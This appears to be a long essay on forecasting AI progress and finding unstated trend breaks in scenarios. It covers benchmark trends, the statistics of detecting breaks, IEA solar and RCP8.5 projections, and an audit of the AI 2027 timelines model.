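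Slow-moving series are even easier to predict, but the usual way of stating the error, as a percentage of the total level rather than of the change, makes forecasts look more accurate. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3 percent too high. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast rise was 53 parts per million and the actual rise was about 43, an error of nearly a quarter.

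A 2013 study by Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that quantitative ones, which include trend extrapolation, were the most accurate overall. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins set out to repeat this kind of test on at least 400 long-term forecasts. All such studies share a bias, because researchers can't grade some vaguely worded forecasts, and the ones they can grade may not be typical.

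The 2013 result fits the proposed method for building AI scenarios, which uses extrapolation to set the dates and quantities in the baseline and judgement to identify events that might make a trend depart from it.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' AI forecasts with what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year.

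Todd, who writes about AI and joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025, also scored his own predictions.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
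| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster expected less than the trend implied, or because the trend itself sped up. Both happened to some extent with forecasts of the time horizon. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. From there, the old doubling time of 7 months gives about 2.3 hours at the end of 2026, and METR's later estimate of 131 days gives about 6.5 hours. A forecast of 3 hours implies a doubling time of about 6 months, so most forecasters stayed close to the old trend when a faster one had already begun. But the horizon grew even faster than the 131-day trend, which would have put it at 3 hours in August 2026, four months later than it actually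 got there. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October.

FrontierMath is a clearer case of a forecast falling below the trend. Scores on the benchmark passed Todd's figure in December 2025, a year early. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month was 155, exactly on Epoch AI's trend line, so his forecast was already too low before AI progress in general had departed from its trend.

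The rest of the rise looks stranger than it was because percentages are a misleading scale for progress. In the statistical model behind the index, a steady gain in ability produces a steady gain in the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Roughly the same applies to a whole benchmark, so scores rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and then level off. Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, an increase in log-odds of about 1.1 a year. From December 2025 to September 2026 the log-odds rose by 3.2, or about 4.2 a year. Over those nine months the best index score went from 155 to 166, almost exactly in line with the trend of 14 points a year. This suggests that general capability did not speed up, though mathematics may have.

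Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, he treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, when going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Second, he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Splitting the difference between the two trends produces a surprisingly small error on the index. A forecaster who assumed 11.9 points a year, halfway between 8.3 and 15.5, would be about 7 points too low after two years, or roughly half a year behind. A half-year delay would be a much larger error on a benchmark in the steep part of its curve, or on a time horizon that doubles every four months. Splitting the difference was also a reasonable hedge for someone who had to give one number, but a scenario has to follow one trend or the other.

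Extrapolation helps little with events that have no past data to extend. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027 (3.8 bits of surprise), partly because he expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve problems with known answers and its ability to make new discoveries.

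These misses are weaker evidence that forecasters are generally too cautious than the length of the table suggests. Several happened because AI stayed on the faster trend, so they should count as little more than one observation. If progress had fallen back to its old pace, the same cautious forecasts would have looked reasonable. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything. Most correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

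### A possible break in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is "just one data point".

In its analysis of the 2024 speed-up, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, then two lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for it. Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for extra parameters. The evidence favoured two lines by a factor of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. When Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines still did better in 80 to 90 percent of cases. The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, but the 90 percent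 range ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

So it took about 20 months of later data to get good, though not overwhelming, evidence that progress had nearly doubled in speed. A gradual change could be harder to detect. Epoch AI notes that its work on detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

Epoch AI fitted its line of 14 points a year to data from 1 September, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so the model's score can be checked against it. The line gives 168 for the week of the release, with a 90 percent interval from about 164 to 174, and the model's score is at the very top of that interval. If the trend hadn't changed, about one new record model in twenty would score that high. With about seven record models a year, at least one should do so in roughly three years out of ten.

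The case for a break looks much stronger without the interval. None of the 13 models used to fit the line is more than about 2 points away from it, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 6 points above. Epoch AI's interval is wider than that scatter suggests because it includes the uncertainty in each model's score, which is often 3 points or more in either direction. Including that uncertainty seems right, since an error in a model's score could make the model look like an outlier.

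Part of the 6 points may also come from a change in the scale. Epoch AI changed its statistical method at about the same time, which according to Bogaart and colleagues changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 3 points between September and November. If other recent models' scores rose by as much, the line would now be at 171, and Claude Fable 5.2 would be 3 points above it. Refitting the line to the November scores would show how much of the gap comes from the scale.

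OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. This makes it less likely that an error in one model's score explains the break, though a shift in the scale would have raised both scores. A break in the index also needn't mean a similar break in models' ability to do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

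The possible explanations imply different scores for the best model in June 2027.

| Explanation | Best score in June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Chance or measurement error, trend unchanged | about 176 |
| A lasting jump, then the old pace | about 182 |
| A lasting jump, and the pace doubles to 28 points a year | about 190 |

Hints should appear before then. If the trend hasn't changed, it won't reach 174 until April, so few models should beat Claude Fable 5.2 over the winter. A run of clear new records by February would be hard to explain as chance.

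### When to redraw the baseline

Redrawing the baseline after each surprising model would turn noise into trend. If nobody ever redrew it, every scenario would eventually count as a departure. A few rules, fixed in advance, can avoid both:

1. Correct changes of measurement immediately, by refitting the whole series on the new scale.
2. Make all other changes on fixed dates, such as every January and July.
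3. Change the trend only if at least two of the latest flagship models from three leading companies fall outside the interval on the same side.
4. Change as little as the data allow. If the new models run parallel to the old line, raise or lower its level. Change the growth rate only if the gap keeps widening.
5. Keep every earlier version, with its date and its errors.

The third rule refers to flagship models because record-setting ones would confirm a break automatically. After a score of 174, the next record has to be higher, whatever the trend is doing. Epoch AI dealt with a similar problem when it tested whether progress had accelerated, because more frequent releases could look like faster progress. It repeated the test using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and again using daily values, and its conclusions held up.

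If the trend hasn't changed, each flagship has about a 5 percent chance of landing above the interval, and the chance that at least two of three do is under 1 percent. The real chance of a false alarm is higher, because an error in the line affects all three comparisons. To test for a change in growth rate, it would therefore be sensible to add Epoch AI's own test, which compares how well each line predicts the next six months of data.

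A baseline that is revised after every surprise can still be tested if every version stays on record, because each version is a forecast that can fail. If the author deletes the old versions, the baseline can never be wrong. A line drawn in April 2024 at the old pace of 8.3 points a year would have reached about 149 by November 2026, 25 points below the actual best score. Keeping that line on record also lets readers judge a scenario written in 2024 against the baseline of its own time, and credit it if it correctly predicted the faster pace.

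Forecasters can use the record of errors to check a baseline and its intervals. A 90 percent interval should contain about nine in ten outcomes, so one that contains only six in ten is too narrow. If the author has to redraw the trend every six months, the baseline isn't predicting much, and scenario writers shouldn't treat small differences from it as departures.

Waiting for enough evidence to confirm a break can lead to forecast errors, as it did for forecasters who distrusted the faster trend in 2025. An author can reduce this risk by publishing a second line next to the baseline while a possible break is unresolved. For the index, that line would currently start at 174. The author can then run a scenario from each starting point, and if the plot works from only one of them, readers should be told which.

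## How to find a trend break that a scenario does not state

Few scenarios list their departures from trend, and an author who does can easily leave some out. Readers can use eight tests to look for unlisted departures. Most need only the text and a calculator, but tests 3 to 5 also need the scenario's equations, if it has any.

### 1. Turn the story into growth rates

Write down every quantity that the scenario gives or implies, with its date. If a quantity goes from *Q*₀ to *Q*₁ in *t* months, its doubling time is

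*d* = *t* / log₂(*Q*₁/*Q*₀).

Suppose the AI systems in a scenario have a time horizon of one hour in January and one working month, or 167 hours, in December. The horizon has doubled about 7.4 times in 11 months, or once every 1.5 months. If it had doubled every 4 months, it would have reached less than 7 hours by December, and if every 7 months, about 3 hours. The scenario therefore assumes that progress sped up relative to either of those trends, even if the author never mentions it.

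Events imply quantities too. If a company in the story replaces its junior programmers with AI, its systems must be able to finish tasks of a certain length at a certain success rate. Translating events into numbers takes judgement, so it helps to make both a generous and a strict estimate. The formula also gives only an average, so it can't distinguish a steady 1.5-month doubling from a single leap in June.

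If growth is superexponential, "doubling time" is ambiguous. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works through an equation in which a quantity grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite. If a doubling time of 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, because growth speeds up, and the quantity becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the quantity becomes infinite after 19 months.

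### 2. Check the inputs against the outputs

AI companies in a scenario need enough chips, power, money and staff for whatever they produce. Suppose the total computation used in the largest training run grows 20-fold in 2027, while the computing power at the largest site only doubles. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so the bigger site and longer run together account for a 2.8-fold increase. The author should explain the remaining factor of about 7, which might come from linking several sites.

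Research is harder to check, but some data now exists. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design machine-learning experiments while a separate AI system wrote the code. They calculated a "compute multiplier", which is the computing time the best human expert on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.4. If research in a scenario goes ten times faster on the same chips, a reader can compare that with 2.3 and ask what explains the difference.

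A scenario's author can always answer that better algorithms made up for the missing chips, and nobody knows how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, but the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold. Some rate in that range could account for almost any shortage of chips. Shortages of power are harder to explain away, because power stations and data centres take years to build.

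### 3. Run the model backwards

If a scenario rests on an equation, a reader can look for a break by putting past dates into it. On the OECD's "Accelerates" curve, which starts at 26 minutes in August 2025, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so going backwards each takes about 11 percent longer. The curve puts the horizon at about 15 seconds in August 2019, while a steady 7-month trend puts it at just over one second. If the steady trend describes the past well, the acceleration has to start in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues openly present the acceleration as a separate scenario, but an author who called the same curve a continuation of the trend would be hiding a break at its starting point.

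A scenario's author may be right even if the trend matches the past poorly, because the data may contain a real break. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with a multiplier of 0.28. Extending that pace back to June 2023 gives GPT-4 a multiplier of about 0.0003. Jaffe and Sherburn measured 0.03, which is about a hundred times higher because growth before December 2025 was much slower.

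A good match proves even less, because a grue-like curve also matches the past.

### 4. Change the starting value

With ordinary exponential growth, a lower starting value delays every later milestone by the same amount. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, starting from 1 minute instead of 26 adds 4.7 doublings, or 33 months. On the "Accelerates" curve, the same change delays a horizon of one working month by only 11 months, from 42 months after the start to 53.

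This happens because infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The curve passes every possible value within 70 months, however short the horizon is at the start. What today's AI systems can do hardly affects the answer, which comes almost entirely from the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Critics of *AI 2027* made this objection to one of its forecasting models.

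A scenario can be sound even if changing its starting value barely moves its conclusion. An S-curve for the number of users ends at the same ceiling whether it starts from one million people or ten million, and there may be good evidence for that ceiling. But when the conclusion barely moves, the reader knows to look for an argument about the shape of the curve. The test doesn't help with a plain exponential whose growth rate the author has doubled without saying so, because changing the starting value still moves all the dates.

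### 5. Switch off each term in turn

Models of AI progress often contain several terms that speed growth up or slow it down. Suppose the time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 4 months, and a model adds two accelerating terms to this trend. The first makes each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. The second makes all research 1.5 times as fast because of AI assistance. The table shows the result after two years.

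| Terms switched on | Doublings | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 2,560 hours |
| Shrinking doubling time only | 8.7 | about 16,600 hours |
| Faster research only | 9.0 | about 20,500 hours |
| Both | 21.9 | about 150 million hours |

Each term on its own adds about 3 doublings, but together they add 16. Removing either term from the full model takes away about 13 doublings, so a reader who ran only that test might conclude that each term explains most of the result. When there are only a few terms, it's better to run every combination. Here, the assumption that most needs defending is that the two effects multiply each other, which an author might not have thought of as an assumption.

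The same applies to slowdowns. If a scenario attributes a slowdown to export controls, but removing the controls from its model barely changes the curve, something else in the model is causing the slowdown.

A reader can change the values of terms that are too central to switch off. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of how fast AI's research judgement improves into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. An input that can shift the result by a year and a half belongs on the author's list, whichever value is right.

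Switching off terms won't reveal a break that the author has built into the basic growth rate. Only a comparison with the baseline will.

### 6. Look for a change of measure

TasteVal also shows that whether a trend break appears can depend on the choice of measure. Jaffe and Sherburn used the same experiments to calculate both the compute multiplier and a "performance multiplier", which compares how good the final results were, regardless of computing time. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. The performance multiplier doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break.

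Over two years, doubling every 3 months gives a 256-fold increase, while doubling every 14.6 months gives about a 3-fold one. If a scenario used the performance multiplier up to 2025 and the compute multiplier after that, AI research would seem to speed up sharply only because the multiplier had changed.

You can catch this by writing the full definition next to every number: the success rate, the unit of time, the set of tasks, and whether the figure is for the best model or the average one. It's harder to catch a measure whose meaning shifts while its name stays the same. For example, no definition would reveal the easy stretch that Fithian found in METR's tasks.

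### 7. Look for trends that stop without comment

A reader can find an unstated trend break by working out what the scenario implies for each series in the baseline, including those it never mentions. This check is at least as important for scenarios in which AI progress slows as for those in which it speeds up.

The best-known example comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the solar projections in the agency's main scenario with actual installations. In edition after edition, the projected amount of new solar capacity installed each year stays roughly constant. As actual installations grew, the IEA raised the starting point of its projections to match, but kept them flat from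 there.

Assuming constant additions implies a steep fall in the growth rate, though it may look neutral. At the end of 2018 the world had roughly 500 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity and was adding about 100 GW a year, so adding the same amount the next year meant growth of 20 percent. After five years of constant additions, the total would be 1,000 GW and growth would be down to 10 percent. Solar energy had grown by 42.5 percent a year over the three decades to 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

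The 2018 edition went further and showed annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. By October 2025, the IEA expected the world to add nearly 600 GW that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) repeats, with some impatience, the agency's standard defence that it explores what could happen under different assumptions and doesn't forecast the future. Its main scenario covered only existing and announced policies. That justifies leaving out subsidies that no government had proposed, but it doesn't explain why installations would stop growing under existing policies, particularly when panels kept getting cheaper.

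The IEA's defenders can also point out that commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, a level the industry had already passed when the article appeared. BloombergNEF's 2019 forecast for 2021 was 124 to 157 GW, which it later raised to 160 to 209 GW. They can also cite a study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, summarised in pv magazine, which found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, although those for solar were too low throughout.

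Plain extrapolation would also have been wrong. If additions had grown by 42.5 percent a year from 100 GW in 2018, they would have reached about 1,200 GW in 2025, twice the real figure. The flat line was too low by a factor of about six. So growth did slow, but much less than the IEA's scenarios implied.

In the Current Policies Scenario of the 2025 *Outlook*, additions again stay flat, at about their 2024 level. But pv magazine reports that this time the agency gives a reason, mainly the growing difficulty of integrating so much solar power into electricity systems. This projection may be as wrong as the earlier ones, but a reader can at least check whether grids are really the obstacle.

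### 8. Read the conditions attached to the forecast

Forecasters often state the conditions on a projection openly. In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024*, the Stated Policies Scenario is based on the policies now in force around the world, while the Announced Pledges Scenario assumes that governments meet all their energy and climate targets in full and on time. Problems arise when other people quote the numbers without the conditions, as they did with the American population forecast that Revelle described.

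Something similar happened to RCP8.5, an emissions pathway that climate scientists have used in thousands of studies. It's the highest of four pathways and is named for the extra heating from greenhouse gases in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, say it assumes a large population, fairly slow growth in incomes, modest technological progress, and no climate policy. They called it a "baseline" because it had no target for cutting emissions.

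RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). In the scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold, partly because people turn coal into motor fuel once the oil runs out. Many scientists and journalists nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nobody acted. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The modellers share some of the blame because, as Kummer (2015) points out, Riahi and colleagues had themselves described RCP8.5 as "a relatively conservative business as usual case".

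Test 2 would have raised doubts about the coal projections. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* found that estimates of the world's coal reserves had fallen by two-thirds over two decades, while baseline scenarios kept projecting enormous growth in coal use. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017) attributes these projections to a systematic error in the models, which based future production on all the coal in the ground rather than the coal people could profitably mine. It concludes that RCP8.5 is "exceptionally unlikely".

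Some climate scientists defended RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called it "neither problematic nor misleading", and had argued earlier that year that total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to it. But the pathways differ little in their first fifteen years, so that match is weak evidence about coal use in 2080. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but didn't think this changed much of substance. A better defence is that planners need a worst case, and even Kummer, a critic, grants that RCP8.5 supplied one. High warming also remains possible with emissions below RCP8.5, because the climate may respond more strongly to them than expected. Hausfather and colleagues give a range of 2.1 to 3.7°C for 2100 under a scenario based on current policies.

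The next generation of climate scenarios leaves out RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that emissions this high "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. How much credit climate policy and clean technology deserve depends heavily on the baseline. They have reduced expected warming in 2100 by about 1.7°C relative to RCP8.5, but by about 0.7°C relative to the average of the baseline scenarios, a comparison that Hausfather and colleagues think is easier to justify.

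AI forecasts depend on assumptions too. TasteVal gives a late-2028 date for superintelligence by assuming that progress on small tasks, which each run on one chip and can be scored clearly and quickly, carries over at the same rate to research at leading AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation. A scenario that used the date but left out the assumption would contain a trend break that its author might not know about.

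Reading a scenario's conditions reveals a trend break only if someone wrote those conditions down. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who are unusually careful about this, explain that all their scenarios assume climate change does no damage to economies or populations, and that this assumption matters most for the scenarios with the most warming. Few readers would have guessed it otherwise.

### What statistical tests can add

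Economists have formal tests for breaks in a time series. A reader rarely needs them for a scenario's own projections, which contain no measurement error, so any bend shows up in test 1. The formal tests are useful when an author claims that the trend has *already* changed.

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. The analyst picks a date, fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines before and after the date, and calculates

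*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*k*)].

*S* is the sum of squared errors around the single line, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, *n* is the number of data points, and *k* is the number of parameters in each line (two, for a level and a slope). A large *F* means two lines fit the data better than one by more than chance would readily explain.

The standard version of the test requires the analyst to choose a date in advance. A common alternative, which *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes, is to try every date and keep the one with the most evidence for a break, but this requires a stricter threshold. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the idea to several breaks at once, with a method that finds the set of dates that leaves the smallest total squared error. A test for one break can easily miss two that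 cancel out, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). For example, AI progress might stall for a year and then return to its old pace.

AI series are usually too short for these tests to detect any but large changes. Suppose a capability index gains 8 points a year before a break and 15 after it. Each side of the break has six models, released two months apart, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. The estimated difference between the two slopes then has a standard error of about 4 points a year, more than half the true difference of 7. Even an analyst who knew the date of the break would detect it only about one time in three.

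Jaffe and Sherburn had 17 models and a much larger change. They tested every release date that left at least three models on each side, and found strong evidence of a break in the compute multiplier (*p* < 0.001). The date was less certain, since the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48 percent of resamples. The same date was the best candidate for a break in the performance multiplier, but the evidence wasn't significant (*p* = 0.12). With so few models, that result can't rule out a moderate change.

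More sensitive methods raise more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its own detector on simulated data. The detector usually picked up a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that contained none. An author can use such a detector to decide when to look more closely, but not as the only evidence for a break.

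### Unstated, unjustified and false

The eight tests find breaks that an author hasn't declared. An unstated break may still be well justified, and the prediction that depends on it may come true. The solar and climate projections show that whether a break is stated, whether it is justified and whether the prediction comes true are separate questions.

| Projection | Was the break stated? | Was it justified? | Was the prediction right? |
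|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2018: solar additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | the policy assumption was, but not why growth would stop | poorly | far too low by 2025 |
| IEA, 2025: additions stall at about their 2024 level | yes | perhaps, by the difficulty of integrating solar power | too early to tell |
| Solar keeps growing 42.5 percent a year | there was no break | not applicable | too high by 2025 |
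| RCP8.5 as "business as usual" | its designers listed their assumptions, but many users left them out | poorly, as far as coal is concerned | now implausible |

An unstated break is a fault in the presentation, and the author can often fix it by adding the break to the list of departures. This doesn't make the scenario less likely, though readers may now think it is. If the break is unjustified, the author also has to find evidence for it, choose a smaller change or tell readers that the change is only a stipulation.

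A scenario with no trend breaks can still fail, as the solar extrapolation did, and a badly argued one can succeed by luck. In 2018 a reader could have shown that the IEA's flat line was a sharp break from the trend and that the agency's policy assumption didn't explain the break. But nobody could yet have shown that the line was wrong, because that depended on what happened later.

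## A worked audit of the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its programming work in early 2027. Those systems speed up the company's research, and by the end of the year they far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them the AIs kill everyone.

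The authors also published five research appendices and the code for their simulations, which makes *AI 2027* unusually easy to audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was the year that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely. The authors didn't claim it was the median date, and Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland agreed that they had tried to get the most important points roughly right, such as the timing and shape of AI progress, and that many of the concrete details were unlikely.

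Everything in the story after early 2027 depends on when AI becomes better than people at writing code. One appendix, the timelines forecast, estimates that date. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal published a long critique of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, after checking its code as well as its text.

### How the forecast works

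The forecast is for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. Lifland and a second forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods. The simpler one extends METR's time horizon:

1. Start in early 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Extend it along a curve. Each forecaster gave roughly 40 percent probability to an "exponential" curve and about the same to a "superexponential" one.
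3. Stop when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median for this was 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
5. Shorten the total, because better AI will speed up AI research along the way.

The simulation repeats these steps many times with different values for most of the inputs.

In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The appendix describes this in words, and titotal turned it into a formula. Call the first doubling time *T*₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shrinks *α*. The first *n* doublings then take

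*t* = *T*₀ × [1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*] / *α*.

Rearranging gives (1 − *α*)^*n* = 1 − *αt*/*T*₀, so the number of doublings by time *t* is ln(1 − *αt*/*T*₀) / ln(1 − *α*). Since the horizon after *n* doublings is *H*₀ × 2^*n*,

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*)).

With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and *α* = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.58 and the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58). The term in brackets reaches zero after *T*₀/*α*, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. The starting value *H*₀ does not affect that date. For later dates the formula gives nonsense, and titotal got a complex number for 2030.

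The value of *α* matters a lot. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to each forecaster's threshold, without accounting for faster research. A month here means 167 working hours, and a year means 2,000.

| Each doubling shrinks by | Reaches 1.5 months after | Reaches 10 years after | Becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
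| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference would put their dates more than two years apart if the doubling time were constant, but it puts them less than eight months apart on the 10 percent curve. This part of the forecast therefore depends mostly on the shrinking doubling time. Yet the original simulation fixed the reduction at 10 percent in every superexponential run, even though it varied most other inputs.

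### What titotal found

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had already tried starting the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. On the 10 percent curve alone, this 60-billion-fold cut delays Jurkovic's threshold by about 15 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. The median probably moved so far because many runs used the other curve.

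A defender could say that nobody proposed the curve for systems with nanosecond horizons, and that doublings might begin to get easier only once tasks last several minutes. That seems fair, but then the starting point of the acceleration is another assumption. Anyone who thinks doublings began to get easier in 2025 has to explain why it happened then.

titotal's next test concerned step 5, the allowance for faster research. In the code, the speed of algorithmic research grows exponentially with the progress that AI has made. If *p* is the progress since the start and *p*_f is the amount needed for a superhuman coder, the speed is

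*V* = *m*₀ × (*m*_f/*m*₀)^(*p*/*p*_f),

where *m*₀ is the speed at the start and *m*_f is the speed when the superhuman coder arrives. The simulation then averages *V* with 1, on the grounds that better algorithms don't increase the supply of computing power.

Nothing in the formula limits it to 2025 onwards, so titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. In the same appendix, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. AI 2027 set the starting speed to about 1.1 to reflect that estimate, but didn't require the speed in 2022 to be about 1, and the formula gave about 0.6. Titotal calculated that meeting both conditions would require a final speed of only 1.17, which would leave hardly any acceleration in the forecast. In the later discussion, a commenter suggested a better repair, which is to split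 progress into a human part that stays constant and an AI part that grows.

The same speed-up applies in the case labelled "exponential". Suppose that a superhuman coder is ten doublings away at 4.5 months each, and that research speed rises from 1.1 to 5 on the way. The 45 months of progress then take about 28 months. The first doubling takes about 4 months and the last takes 1.6, so growth is faster than exponential. A reader who relied only on the exponential case to avoid assuming superexponential growth would therefore still be assuming an acceleration.

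*AI 2027* also included a graph, in a note headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", that showed a smooth curve passing through METR's data. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of it with new models added. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve, which was only "meant to give a rough sense". According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the simulation used 10 percent. The graph also left out the two earliest models, which fitted the curve less well, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when the right figure was 15. When Lifland plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the published curve did not resemble them.

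titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the formula above, with a first doubling of about 4.6 months and each doubling 8.4 percent shorter than the last. In the other, growth speeds up more gently. Both have three adjustable parameters and they fit about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This is Goodman's problem again, this time with curves that someone might seriously propose.

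To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves and gave each a plausible story.

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential case, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
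| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a 10-hour horizon | never | never |

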